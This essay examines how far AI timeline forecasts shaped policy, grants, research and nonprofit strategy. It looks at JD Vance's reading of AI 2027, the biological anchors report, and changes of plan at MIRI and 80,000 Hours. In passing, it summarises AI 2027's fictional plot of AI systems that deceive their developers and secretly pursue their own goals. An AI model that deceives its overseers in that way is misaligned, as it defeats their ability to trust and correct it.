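In a May 2025 interview in Rome (*JD Vance on his faith and Trump’s most controversial policies*), Vice President JD Vance discussed AI with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat and said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." The blogger thezvi reprinted long passages of the exchange about AI, including this remark, in *AI #117*.

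Vance named neither the paper nor its author, but he almost certainly meant AI 2027, which had been out for less than two months. Douthat (2025) had interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo about it earlier that month in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Vance added that he hadn't listened to the podcast, which makes his claim more believable, since someone trying to flatter Douthat would have said he had heard the episode too. Douthat replied that anyone who had read the paper had got the gist. Vance never said how he had come across the scenario, how much of it he had read or whether he believed it.

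Vance's other answers suggest that he either hadn't accepted the scenario's main forecast or didn't want to alarm voters by repeating it. On jobs, he expected "a relatively slow pace of change". He said there are more bank tellers now than when the cash machine arrived, and predicted that AI would let truck drivers sleep and earn more. In AI 2027, AI can do the work of software engineers by early 2027, and Kokotajlo had agreed with Douthat that most jobs would be safe for 18 months.

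He worried more about teenagers who prefer chatbots to people, and about waking up "very soon" in a world without cybersecurity, where nobody's bank account is safe. He mentioned the paper just after the remark about cybersecurity, which is weak evidence that the scenario contributed to that fear. If it did, this was conceptual use in Carol Weiss's sense.

### The question about a pause

Douthat's last question on AI was whether the US government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. The outcome of AI 2027 depends on much the same choice. In the third quarter of its fictional 2027, researchers at the leading American company find signs that their AI systems are deceiving them, and the company must choose between an easy fix and a thorough one.

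Vance said twice that he didn't know. He asked whether Americans would find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if the United States paused and China didn't. He then said that the American government wasn't equipped to provide moral leadership on AI and that he hoped the Catholic Church would.

thezvi found this much better than expected and took it as an opening bid, meaning that Vance would pause if it were necessary and China did the same. There is something to this. American politicians have long approached new technology by asking how to beat China, and Vance could easily have dismissed the idea of a pause. But he never said that he would pause if China did. thezvi supplied that half of the bargain. Vance proposed no talks with Beijing either, and a politician who wanted to reject a pause politely could have given the same answer.

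The race with China is also a large part of AI 2027. Kokotajlo told Douthat that if the United States held back its superintelligence while China deployed its own, China would have better products and fleets of drones that could defeat the American military. A reader could easily finish the scenario more afraid of falling behind than of losing control. AI 2027 may therefore have influenced Vance in the direction its authors least wanted, or he may already have held his view of China and found it confirmed in the scenario. His answer is about equally likely in either case, so it is little evidence for one over the other.

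### Vance before and after

His other public statements are a better test because they can be put in chronological order. According to GZERO Media, Vance had claimed before AI 2027 appeared that tech companies talked about existential risk as a lobbying tactic to get friendlier regulation. In Paris in February 2025, he told an international AI summit that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, he also suggested there that companies asking for rules might want to crush their future competitors. On March 18, about two weeks before the scenario came out, he said that America shouldn't be suspicious of AI, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

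In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and other company heads gave similar warnings. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) quotes Vance's response. Vance thought it weird that so many AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them", said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", and didn't think Americans should be scared of anything. He also said that the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it intelligently. But he had voiced the same suspicion of the companies in Paris, and reading AI 2027 evidently hadn't removed it.

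He had become more pessimistic on other subjects. According to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The military needs religious freedom in the AI age* (2026), he told graduating Air Force officers in 2026 that humans, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions, and he endorsed the pope's encyclical. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) describes him as uneasy about people treating AI as a person. These are religious and social objections, like those he had raised with Douthat in Rome. AI 2027 is an unlikely source for them, because the main danger it describes is an AI that secretly pursues its own goals.

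The clearest change concerned cybersecurity. In April 2026, Vance held a call with Amodei, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the heads of Google and Microsoft, and told them, "We all need to work together on this." TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* attributes his concern to a White House briefing on Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find security flaws in widely used software. The administration then began discussing a government review of new models before their release, an idea its officials had mocked. Platformer also attributes the change to Mythos. Its columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but TheWrap gives the same explanation. Both accounts may come from the same officials.

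The timing also favours Mythos as the explanation. Vance had read AI 2027 by May 2025, yet in spring 2026 the administration was still pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety bills. A vice president can't set policy alone, so this doesn't prove his own views had stayed the same. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how his thinking might translate into policy, at least on jobs. But anyone who says the scenario changed the administration's decisions has to explain why they hardly changed in the year after he read it.

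AI 2027 may have prepared Vance to take the Mythos briefing seriously, since he had talked about the end of cybersecurity eleven months earlier. If so, officials who hadn't read the scenario should have reacted less strongly to the same briefing. But Platformer describes alarm across a growing number of federal agencies, and the National Security Agency was soon using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. It seems unlikely that all these people needed a scenario to see the problem.

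Vance's remark is therefore excellent evidence that he encountered AI 2027, weak evidence that it affected his beliefs, and hardly any evidence that it influenced a decision. Gary Marcus used the remark to argue that the scenario had shaped national policy, but that claim needs evidence of an influence on decisions.

### Other officials and the authors

First-hand statements from other officials are harder to use. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry about the AI 2027 team's later dates. His anger suggests that he knew the scenario and thought other people took it seriously, but it doesn't show that he ever took it seriously himself.

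Kokotajlo's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 is more promising evidence, mainly for what the senators said. A senator who asks about a particular episode in AI 2027 has read it, or has a staff member who did.

AI 2027's authors can also report whom they briefed. They should be reliable about who attended, which an appointment diary could confirm. They know much less about what the officials did afterward, and polite officials tell most guests that the meeting was valuable. Writers who want powerful readers may also count being read as success. When Vance's remark became public, thezvi quoted the writer Patrick McKenzie calling it "another win for the essay meta", meaning the strategy of writing essays in the hope that such people will read them. McKenzie argued that politicians will read something, so it may as well be yours, which is sensible advice about exposure.

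### How researchers interview officials

A columnist with many subjects to cover can't spend ten minutes asking where a vice president found a document. Researchers can ask about such steps, which published documents leave out, in elite interviews with people who took part in a decision or watched it closely.

A random sample of officials would consist mostly of people who had nothing to do with the decision being studied. Researchers therefore use purposive sampling, choosing people for the roles they held, and often add snowball sampling, in which each interviewee suggests others. Nathan and Hyams (2021) used both in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*. They began with trusted contacts and direct approaches to organisations, and they credit those connections with getting them interviews with some very senior people. But contacts tend to recommend people who think as they do, so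 a study of AI 2027 that began with its authors' friends would end up interviewing mostly people who admire the scenario. It would be safer to begin with a list of everyone who worked on a decision, whatever they thought of the scenario.

Anonymity makes officials more willing to admit, for example, that nobody on a committee read the report it cited, but it also makes their claims harder to check. If an unnamed aide says that Vance got AI 2027 from a friend, other researchers can't check this against the aide's diary, or tell whether a second unnamed source is the same aide talking to another interviewer. The interviewer can check the diary privately and publish only the result, but readers then have to trust the interviewer.

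The wording of questions matters as much as who answers them. When Douthat asked Vance about a pause, he mentioned "the arms race component" in the question, referring back to something Vance had said. That was fair for a journalist, but a researcher couldn't treat the reply as evidence that China was the first thing on Vance's mind. An interviewer studying AI 2027 would do better to avoid mentioning the title for as long as possible and see whether the official brings it up.

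| Question that suggests its answer | More open question | Record that could check the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI 2027 convince you that AGI was close? | When did you begin to expect AGI within a few years, and what were you reading at the time? | Emails and memos from those months |
| Did Mythos change the administration's mind? | What happened in the weeks before work began on reviewing models? | Meeting diaries and the earliest draft |
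| Did you reject a pause because of China? | Which options did your office consider, and how did it narrow them down? | Options papers and minutes |

### What policymakers told Nathan and Hyams

Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people for 30 to 80 minutes each, from late 2019 through 2020. Some were civil servants working for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and the others came from civil society and business. All worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology, though not always on catastrophic risks. Nathan and Hyams asked open questions about their work, the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well governments were dealing with those dangers and what stood in the way.

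The researchers then labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into four themes. *Scepticism* was the widespread view that existing policies were inadequate. A UN official working on health security said in early 2020, "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late", and someone who wrote AI policy wasn't sure what the international response to a big AI crisis would be. *Realism* covered the links between these failures and deeper problems in national and international politics. *Influence* covered how much policymakers thought they could change, including their caution about idealism and the language they used for catastrophic risks. *Governance outside of government* covered alternatives to state action, which several interviewees considered the most promising.

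Several interviewees also said that governments are reactive and improve their systems only after a disaster of some size. This is close to the capability-shock explanation, and the response to Mythos fits it, although Mythos was a warning and not a disaster. The interviews took place years before *Situational Awareness* and AI 2027, so nobody was trying to explain away either one. But the interviewees were giving opinions about how policy works, which officials can get wrong. A sample of 16 people chosen for their jobs also can't show how common the opinion is.

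The study is more useful as a baseline. If officials in similar jobs now brought up dates for AGI without prompting, and those in 2020 hadn't, a forecast could explain the change, but so could ChatGPT.

### North Carolina, before and after a plan

Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, studied a policy while officials were still making it. North Carolina released an AI roadmap in July 2026. The researchers used public membership records to pick nine members of the council that advised on it, covering all four subcommittees. They interviewed five in April and June, before the release, and the other four between July and September 8.

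The two groups were made up of different people, so the study can't show that anyone changed their mind. If the later group sounded more confident, the reason might be the roadmap or who was in the group. To find out whether a forecast changes beliefs, a researcher would have to interview the same officials before and after they read it, preferably along with colleagues who never read it. This is hard to arrange because nobody knows in advance which document will become famous.

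The timing also helped because members interviewed before the release didn't yet know the result of the process they were describing, so they had less room to tidy up their accounts. They talked about making decisions with limited knowledge, staff and time, which official documents rarely mention, and the researchers added these limits to their framework. One member, interviewed after the release, said that some commitments had been paced to suit the people who would have to carry them out.

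Council members gave four main reasons for the roadmap's form: AI was coming whether people liked it or not, the states that organised first would win, the future was too uncertain for a ten-year plan, and the public had to trust the process. The first two resemble arguments in *Situational Awareness* and AI 2027, but neither depends on a date for AGI. The third reverses the usual account of how timelines affect policy. The council planned for the near term because it was uncertain about the future, rather than because it expected a particular event soon.

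The interviews also show why one witness isn't enough, because individual council members gave only part of the council's view of the AI companies. One described the industry as "begging for guardrails", almost the words Vance used two months after the roadmap came out. Another warned that the big model providers had "their own interests".

To protect the members, Gaikwad and colleagues left out their roles and, in the most specific accounts, even their pseudonyms. They also measured how consistently researchers labelled the transcripts and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is a good score for agreement about what members had said, but the members could still have misremembered or left things out.

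### Memory, credit and silence

Later events change how people remember the past. After Mythos, officials might sincerely recall having worried about AI and hacking all along, even if they hadn't. The May 2025 transcript confirms that Vance had, but most officials don't have a published interview to check against. Researchers can ask officials for their recollections first, then show them diary entries or emails from the time. If an official's account changes, researchers should report both versions.

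A more obvious problem is that people may want credit for the scenario's influence. An aide who gave it to Vance would look prescient if it had mattered, and a nonprofit that depends on donations has reason to report that important people listened. Critics can also exaggerate its influence. Marcus thinks AI 2027 was unsound, and its mistakes would matter more if it had guided a government. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, complained of a "doomer industrial complex", and he might rather blame a change of policy on fearmongering than admit that the models had become dangerous.

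Sacks's attitude also gave other officials a reason to keep quiet. A staff member persuaded by AI 2027 would have gained little by saying so in the White House in 2025, so the lack of public citations from that period is only weak evidence that the report had no influence. By summer 2026 the government was worried about Mythos, and officials could more easily claim an early interest in the risks. Someone who had said nothing in 2025 might then have exaggerated that interest.

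Interviews with opponents are valuable when what they say goes against their own interests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 25% chance the scenario made a difference to a decision. The aide who passed it on says it was crucial. If there is a 90% chance he would say so when it did make a difference and a 60% chance when it didn't, his statement raises the probability only to 33%. Suppose instead that the statement comes from an official who fought the decision, thought the scenario was nonsense and would be embarrassed to have lost to it. If there is a 30% chance she would say so when it did make a difference and a 3% chance when it didn't, her statement raises the probability to 77%.

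An official could be repeating office gossip, so the interviewer should ask what she saw herself and when. If she remembers a meeting where someone read a page of AI 2027 aloud, the interviewer should then find the date of that meeting and compare it with the dates of the drafts.

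## Grant records and research output after the biological anchors report

Influence on grants and research should be easier to check than influence on a vice president, because foundations publish lists of their grants and researchers usually cite the work they build on. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report is a good test because people have credited or blamed it both for the grants of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and for starting a line of research.

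### From brain computation to a date

Cotra used six guesses at how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. The table gives the typical values and weights from Epoch AI's summary. The "horizon" is the time it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse.

| Anchor | Basis of the guess | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
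| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
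| None | All six guesses are much too low | more | 10% |

For the medium-horizon anchor, Cotra estimated how many operations the brain performs per second, assumed that the model would need about as many for each second of experience, and multiplied by the seconds of training required, which gives 3 × 10³⁴ operations. She assumed that better algorithms would cut this about a thousandfold by 2040, to 3 × 10³¹. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, so a dollar that bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020 would buy about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ in 2040. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years, from $1 billion in 2025 to about $180 billion in 2040, which is still below her cap of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. That would buy 4.6 × 10³⁰ operations, but the training run would need six or seven times as many. Each anchor is a wide range, however.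 If a quarter of the medium-horizon range lies below the affordable amount, this anchor, which has a weight of 30%, adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of transformative AI by 2040. Adding the contributions of all the anchors gives the total chance by 2040, and subtracting the total for 2039 gives the chance for 2040 alone.

The full model gave a probability of transformative AI of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her estimates to 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050, with a median of 2040, mainly because she thought AI that could automate AI research would be enough, since it could quickly produce the other capabilities needed.

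Forecasters now more often extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), for example, projected that if this length doubled every 170 days, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. The AI 2027 team forecasts when AI will fully automate coding, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* gives median dates of 2029 for Daniel Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for Eli Lifland.

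### Open Philanthropy's grants

The foundation had decided to prioritize AI well before Cotra wrote her report. Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* dates its first AI work to 2015. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, one of the foundation's leaders, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He wrote that AI would probably be a focus area even without this view, but that the view was "important" to prioritizing the cause "as highly as we're planning to". This is excellent evidence that Karnofsky's own timeline influenced the foundation's spending.

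According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the foundation then asked Cotra, a member of its staff, for a report on when human-level AI would arrive. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she said the foundation was already interested in reducing the risks. An organisation that has decided AI matters is more likely to pay for a 200-page report on when it will arrive, so the foundation's existing priority probably caused the forecast. The funder also shaped the question. Cotra adapted her definition of transformative AI from Karnofsky's 2016 post, and later gave a probability for 2036 to check his estimate.

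A commissioned forecast can still change a funder's mind, and the foundation might have moved its money elsewhere if Cotra had forecast transformative AI for 2150. But her original model gave it a probability of about 15% by 2036, close to what Karnofsky had said four years earlier. In November 2021, with the report available, he still wrote "at least 10%" for 2036. He has since said that his 2021 estimates broadly describe what he had thought for several years before.

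A proper test would be to sort the grants by year and purpose and look for a change in the trend after September 2020, when Cotra posted her draft. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis of 107 grants, instead fits one straight line to the annual totals. It finds a rise of about $9 million a year, though the line accounts for only 40% of the variation. A single line would hide any jump in 2021, and it would also rise if the foundation had just kept expanding a programme it started in 2015. By May 2025 the total had passed 320 grants and $450 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. Much of that growth could be a response to ChatGPT.

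The purposes of the grants changed more visibly. Berger and Oehlsen describe the early grants as support for academic research, new policy institutes and training for people entering the field. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of the money, lists $863,000 in September 2024 for a test of AI's ability to do AI research and $1.7 million in October for a test of its cybersecurity skills. The grant for the AI research test fits Cotra's revised view that automated AI research is the threshold to watch. But many people had reached that view by 2024, and nobody could have run such tests on the models of 2019. Other grants served the same purposes as before, including $5.4 million in the 2025 records for an AI governance programme at Oxford.

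The most direct claim that the report controlled grants comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which sought the foundation's money. Yudkowsky (2025) argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that the foundation's long timelines and low estimates of catastrophe were "in control of funding". He recalled foundation staff telling him in person that Cotra's report represented its view and that MIRI should expect decisions to rest on roughly that view.

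Replies to Yudkowsky partly confirmed this. A researcher with some inside knowledge agreed that a median of about 30 years was a fair summary of the foundation's view around 2020, but doubted that it made much difference to grants for technical research. While working at a centre the foundation funded, he had asked a member of the foundation's staff for an opinion and got no answer, because the foundation didn't want grantees adapting their beliefs to its own. The philosopher William MacAskill remembered people around the foundation generally expecting AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast. Another participant cited a grant report in which the foundation chose to give MIRI $0.5 million, the bottom of a range that went up to $1.5 million, because of the signal a larger grant would send. If that was the reason, MIRI's difficulties had at least one cause unrelated to timelines.

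Karnofsky's reply explains why the median may have mattered so little. He says that from 2016 to 2022 he repeatedly asked what the foundation should do if AI were ten, five or three years away. Several participants added that work aimed at such short timelines seemed more likely to make a difference, since other people would have time to help if AI came later. A funder who reasons this way cares much more about whether the chance of AI by 2036 is 10% or 0.1% than about whether the median is 2040 or 2050.

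These recollections come from people defending their record after long timelines had begun to look bad. Cotra's 2022 account is better evidence because it predates the argument. She wrote that her shorter timelines should in theory move money from other risks, such as pandemics, to AI. In practice they didn't, because the foundation already wanted to spend more on AI than its staff could evaluate. She expected the biggest effect to be on how forcefully she recruited people.

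The report may still have swayed particular grants. Open Philanthropy says it has no single institutional view on AI, and Karnofsky wrote in an essay for the foundation that its process gives major weight to individual programme officers. An officer's internal case for a grant, written in 2021 and citing Cotra's probabilities, would be far better evidence of this influence than the annual totals.

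### Research that built on the report

The evidence of influence on research is stronger. Well over 100 later posts and comments link to Cotra's original post, *Draft report on AI timelines*. Many are duplicates, since authors often post the same text on two forums, and a link may be only a passing mention. Some titles are more informative, such as "The effect of horizon length on scaling laws" (2023), which studies the quantity that Cotra had named as her largest uncertainty.

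Tom Davidson's takeoff model is the clearest case of the report's influence on later research. Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, kept Cotra's framework and added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He published the model in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, but an engineer on the project says the basic version was in a spreadsheet by December 2021, so ChatGPT can't have prompted it. Davidson's model also underestimates growth in usable computation, as Cotra's does, so most of John Crox's 2025 criticisms of his model apply to hers too. Shared mistakes like this one and the misquoted survey figures are a useful sign of a common origin. Davidson also influenced Cotra, who credited his research in her 2022 revision.

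Davidson's other work shows why a later publication date isn't enough to establish that Cotra's draft influenced a paper. In March 2021, six months after the draft, he published a forecast based on "semi-informative priors", which estimates the chance of AGI from general reasoning about how long ambitious research projects take. Davidson and Cotra had the same employer and wrote on the same subject, but his forecast doesn't need her model.

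Some of Epoch AI's work depends on the report, but some could have happened without it. Its staff published a visual guide to the report in 2022, thanked Cotra for detailed feedback and wrote that people working on AI governance had reportedly begun using her results. Epoch also measures trends in training computation, which a group could have done without Cotra because OpenAI had published a study of the same trend in 2018. Her model did make those measurements more valuable, because it could use them to estimate when advanced AI would arrive. The report and Epoch's work also share a cause, since the same funder supported both. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* records a grant of $4.1 million over two years, partly to help forecast advanced AI, after earlier support in 2023.

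Kokotajlo, the reader who wanted all discussion of timelines to begin with Cotra's framework, connects the report to AI 2027. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, he recalled changing each parameter in her spreadsheet to what he thought more accurate and getting a median of about 2030. He said this shifted his intuitions. Another participant insisted that his later models obviously weren't built on hers. These accounts could both be true if the spreadsheet changed his beliefs and he then found other ways to argue for them.

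Scott Alexander also credits Cotra with introducing "time horizons", a term now common because of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. But METR uses the term for the length of a task, measured by how long it takes a person, while Cotra used it for how long a model must wait for useful feedback in training. Because the meanings differ, the shared term is weak evidence that METR's method came from her report.

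### The critics

Yudkowsky criticized the biological anchors method in 2021. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that you can learn little about one from the other, and that some new approach would make the calculation irrelevant before 2050. A defender called it the worst way to predict timelines "except all those other approaches that have been tried". Alexander defends it by arguing that progress has so far come from more computation and better use of it, as Cotra assumed, and that no change of approach has been large enough to invalidate the model. He concedes that Yudkowsky was right to expect shorter timelines.

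The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the report's result depended almost entirely on Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computation. Alexander thinks nostalgebraist picked the wrong parameter but was right that one or two parameters decided the answer. The important one was algorithmic progress, which Cotra estimated at about 30% a year, compared with 200% in estimates from later data. Cotra relied mainly on one study of image recognition and said she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, correctly guessed in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than she estimated. He also criticised her for using single values where she should have used ranges, which made the model overconfident.

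Matthew Barnett replied to Yudkowsky that the date might still be right. Cotra's definition requires AI capable of raising world economic growth to 20–30% a year, and Barnett's median for that is about 2045.

These critics wouldn't have written these arguments without the report, so it set part of their agenda even when it didn't persuade them. It also gave them numbers to correct. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, the estimated date for AGI moved to 2030.

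### Scenarios after AI 2027

In October 2025, Alexander's programme ACX Grants gave $30,000 to Bengusu Ozcan's team at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, to raise awareness of AGI among EU policymakers. In its announcement, the programme said it was "encouraged by the reception" in the United States of the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues. Funders rarely cite a forecast so plainly in grant records as a reason for funding. But Alexander had co-written the scenario, and he was encouraged by the attention it got rather than by its date for AGI.

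The grant paid for overheads and a dashboard for a team that was already producing scenarios. CFG's *The future of AI* has five scenarios, which differ in how fast AI improves and how many organisations control it. Each has two endings, as AI 2027 does, and features invented companies. But the introduction and first scenario don't mention AI 2027, and progress stalls in that scenario. Planners were writing contrasting futures long before 2025, so the shared format is weak evidence that CFG borrowed from AI 2027.

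AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by contrast, cites AI 2027 in its second sentence. It recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the starting timeline as similar to AI 2027's. Kokotajlo and Lifland worked on both AI 2027 and *AI 2040*, so this is a team continuing its own project and is little evidence that AI 2027 influenced anyone else.

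### Dependence or only a shared subject

The table shows which records pass the counterfactual test for influence.

| Record | Link to the forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's AI grants after 2020 | Same subject; the priority dates from 2015–16 | No dependence shown |
| Davidson's takeoff model | Extends Cotra's framework | Dependence |
| Kokotajlo's 2030 estimate | He says he altered her spreadsheet | Dependence, on his own account |
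| Critiques of biological anchors | Argue with its assumptions | Dependence |
| Epoch's guide to the report | Explains it, with Cotra's feedback | Dependence |
| Epoch's computation data | Same subject and a shared funder | Possible, not shown |
| METR's time horizons | Same term, different quantity | Not shown |
| ACX grant to the CFG team | Gives AI 2027's reception as a reason | Dependence on its reception |
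| CFG's scenarios | Similar format | Not shown |
| *AI 2040* | Cites AI 2027 and shares authors | Dependence within one team |

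## Reasons safety organisations and AI companies gave for changing plans

An organisation that drops its plan usually has to explain why to its donors and staff, whereas foundations seldom publish the reasoning behind a grant. These explanations tend to mix three reasons. A forecast may have convinced the leaders that time was short, a new model may have alarmed them, or the old plan may not have worked. Only the first would make a forecast the cause of the change, and the order of events often helps to tell the reasons apart.

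### MIRI gives up on solving the problem in time

For most of its history, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on how to build AI far smarter than people without causing a catastrophe. It now tries to persuade governments to stop anyone from building such AI. MIRI explained the change in a strategy update in January 2024. That May, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) described the objective as convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

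In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI started scaling back its alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals people intend) around that time, two years before ChatGPT was released. It spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone".

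MIRI's new plan took shape in 2023. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected, but the public's reaction probably did more to settle the direction, because better models could make MIRI more pessimistic about research without giving it any reason to think that policy would work. In Time, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive that year, attended one of Chuck Schumer's Senate forums on AI, which Schumer opened by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. MIRI wrote that at the start of the year it would not have predicted that level of interest.

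The update also reports that in autumn 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on the number of years to AGI and got a median of 9 and a mean of 14.6, with one person answering 52. But MIRI's turn to policy was already under way by then, and MIRI wrote that it "already had short timelines" before the new models appeared. Short timelines therefore can't explain why it changed plans when it did.

Belief in short timelines probably still mattered. Research can only be too slow if there is a deadline, and staff who expected AGI in 2100 could have responded to the disappointment of 2020 by trying another line of research. Short timelines may therefore have been necessary for the change even if no particular forecast triggered it. MIRI had also changed course several times before. It began in 2000 with the aim of building smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, and it changed its focus around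 2003, 2006, 2013 and 2017, before any of the four main forecasts existed except the first AI Impacts survey. Another change by the mid-2020s was fairly likely in any case.

MIRI's accounts confirm that it changed what it spends money on, though the change does not show in its total spending. MIRI (2024) reported annual spending of between $5.4 million and $7.7 million from 2019 to 2023, and spending in 2025 was about $7.1 million. MIRI (2025) budgeted about $8 million for 2026, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research. Most of the research is now on governance, such as drafting an international agreement to halt superintelligence, and only a small amount of alignment work continues. About seven people work on communications, including Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller but cost MIRI far more than it earned. In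 October 2026 MIRI, which used to publish mathematics, updated a memo collecting Chinese statements in favour of global AI governance.

### 80,000 Hours and "AGI by 2030"

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but also covered subjects such as pandemics, nuclear war and factory farming. On March 20, 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) announced that the organisation would put its proactive effort into helping the arrival of AGI go well. It would keep its old articles online but write few new ones on unrelated subjects, and it would hold jobs outside AI to a higher standard before listing them on its job board.

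In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours thought it plausible that companies would develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It cited the flow of inputs into AI development and the speed of recent progress, and linked to a longer article of its own. *AI 2027* came out two weeks after the announcement, so the published scenario can't have prompted it. But drafts had been circulating, and *Situational Awareness* had been out for nine months, so someone at 80,000 Hours could well have read either.

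Staff at 80,000 Hours seem to have changed their beliefs some time before they changed the plan. One staff member replied to a critic under the announcement that they had been struggling with a website that didn't reflect how urgent they thought AI was. In the announcement, the organisation also credited people who had pressed them on whether their plans matched their timelines. This is decent evidence that timelines affected the decision, but weaker evidence that any one forecast did, because the staff may have formed their views by watching the same AI models as everyone else.

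The organisation then did roughly what it had promised, which included producing much more content. By early 2026 it had 50 staff, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*. The web team had hired three writer-researchers, the video team had doubled to four, and the new edition of the career guide had two extra chapters on AI. Headcounts by team don't show how much of the work concerns AGI, so a proper check of the plan would have to sort articles and podcast episodes from before and after March 2025 by subject.

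Some time after January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed "AGI by 2030" on its strategy page to "AGI within the next decade". In a footnote, the staff say they now think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though they give neither period more than a 50% probability. The organisation left the rest of the plan unchanged. Anyone who reads the page today and skips the footnote will think the 2025 decision was based on the newer forecast, so researchers who study organisations' stated reasons need copies of such pages saved when the decisions were made.

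Keeping the plan may have been reasonable, since someone choosing a career has decades of work ahead, and AGI in 2034 would disrupt it about as much as AGI in 2029. But if five years made no difference to the plan, the date of 2030 mattered less to the argument than it appeared to. A reader, untanglerfish, had anticipated this problem and asked for a public commitment to return to other causes if, for example, AI investment fell below a set amount or models missed a set benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had said it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. Publishing a list of these signs with numerical thresholds would show outsiders how late AGI would have to be before the organisation changed its plan.

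The forecasters also continued their work. By early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo had pushed his median forecast for a fully automated coder back to late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought it forward to mid-2028. The team spent most of those months writing its next scenario.

### Similar expectations, different plans

People who accept the same date can draw opposite conclusions from it. One critic of 80,000 Hours argued that if transformative AI is five years away, experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics need to do their best work now, and that this makes a broad careers service more valuable. One dissenter at MIRI agreed, in a note to the strategy update, that a policy push could help in the short term, but wanted a substantial focus on research and expected more from influencing AI companies over the next one to three years than from regulation. Cotra wrote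 in 2022 that her shorter timeline had not in practice moved money between causes at Open Philanthropy.

GovAI, which studies the governance of AI, kept to its plans, which makes it a useful comparison with 80,000 Hours. Its founders started ten years ago from the premise, speculative at the time, that AI would probably transform the world in the coming decades. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes that transformation as already unfolding, and GovAI is responding by extending its existing work and adding a few themes. The comparison is loose because expecting AI to transform the world is vaguer than expecting AGI by 2030. GovAI also had less reason to change plans, since growing urgency made its existing work more valuable, so changes of plan in response to shorter timelines are visible mainly in groups that were working on something else.

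New funding can also change plans. FAR.AI, a technical safety research group, planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 and to open a governance division. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* attributes this expansion to the new funding. Funders were thus paying for much more of the kind of research that MIRI had come to think was moving too slowly.

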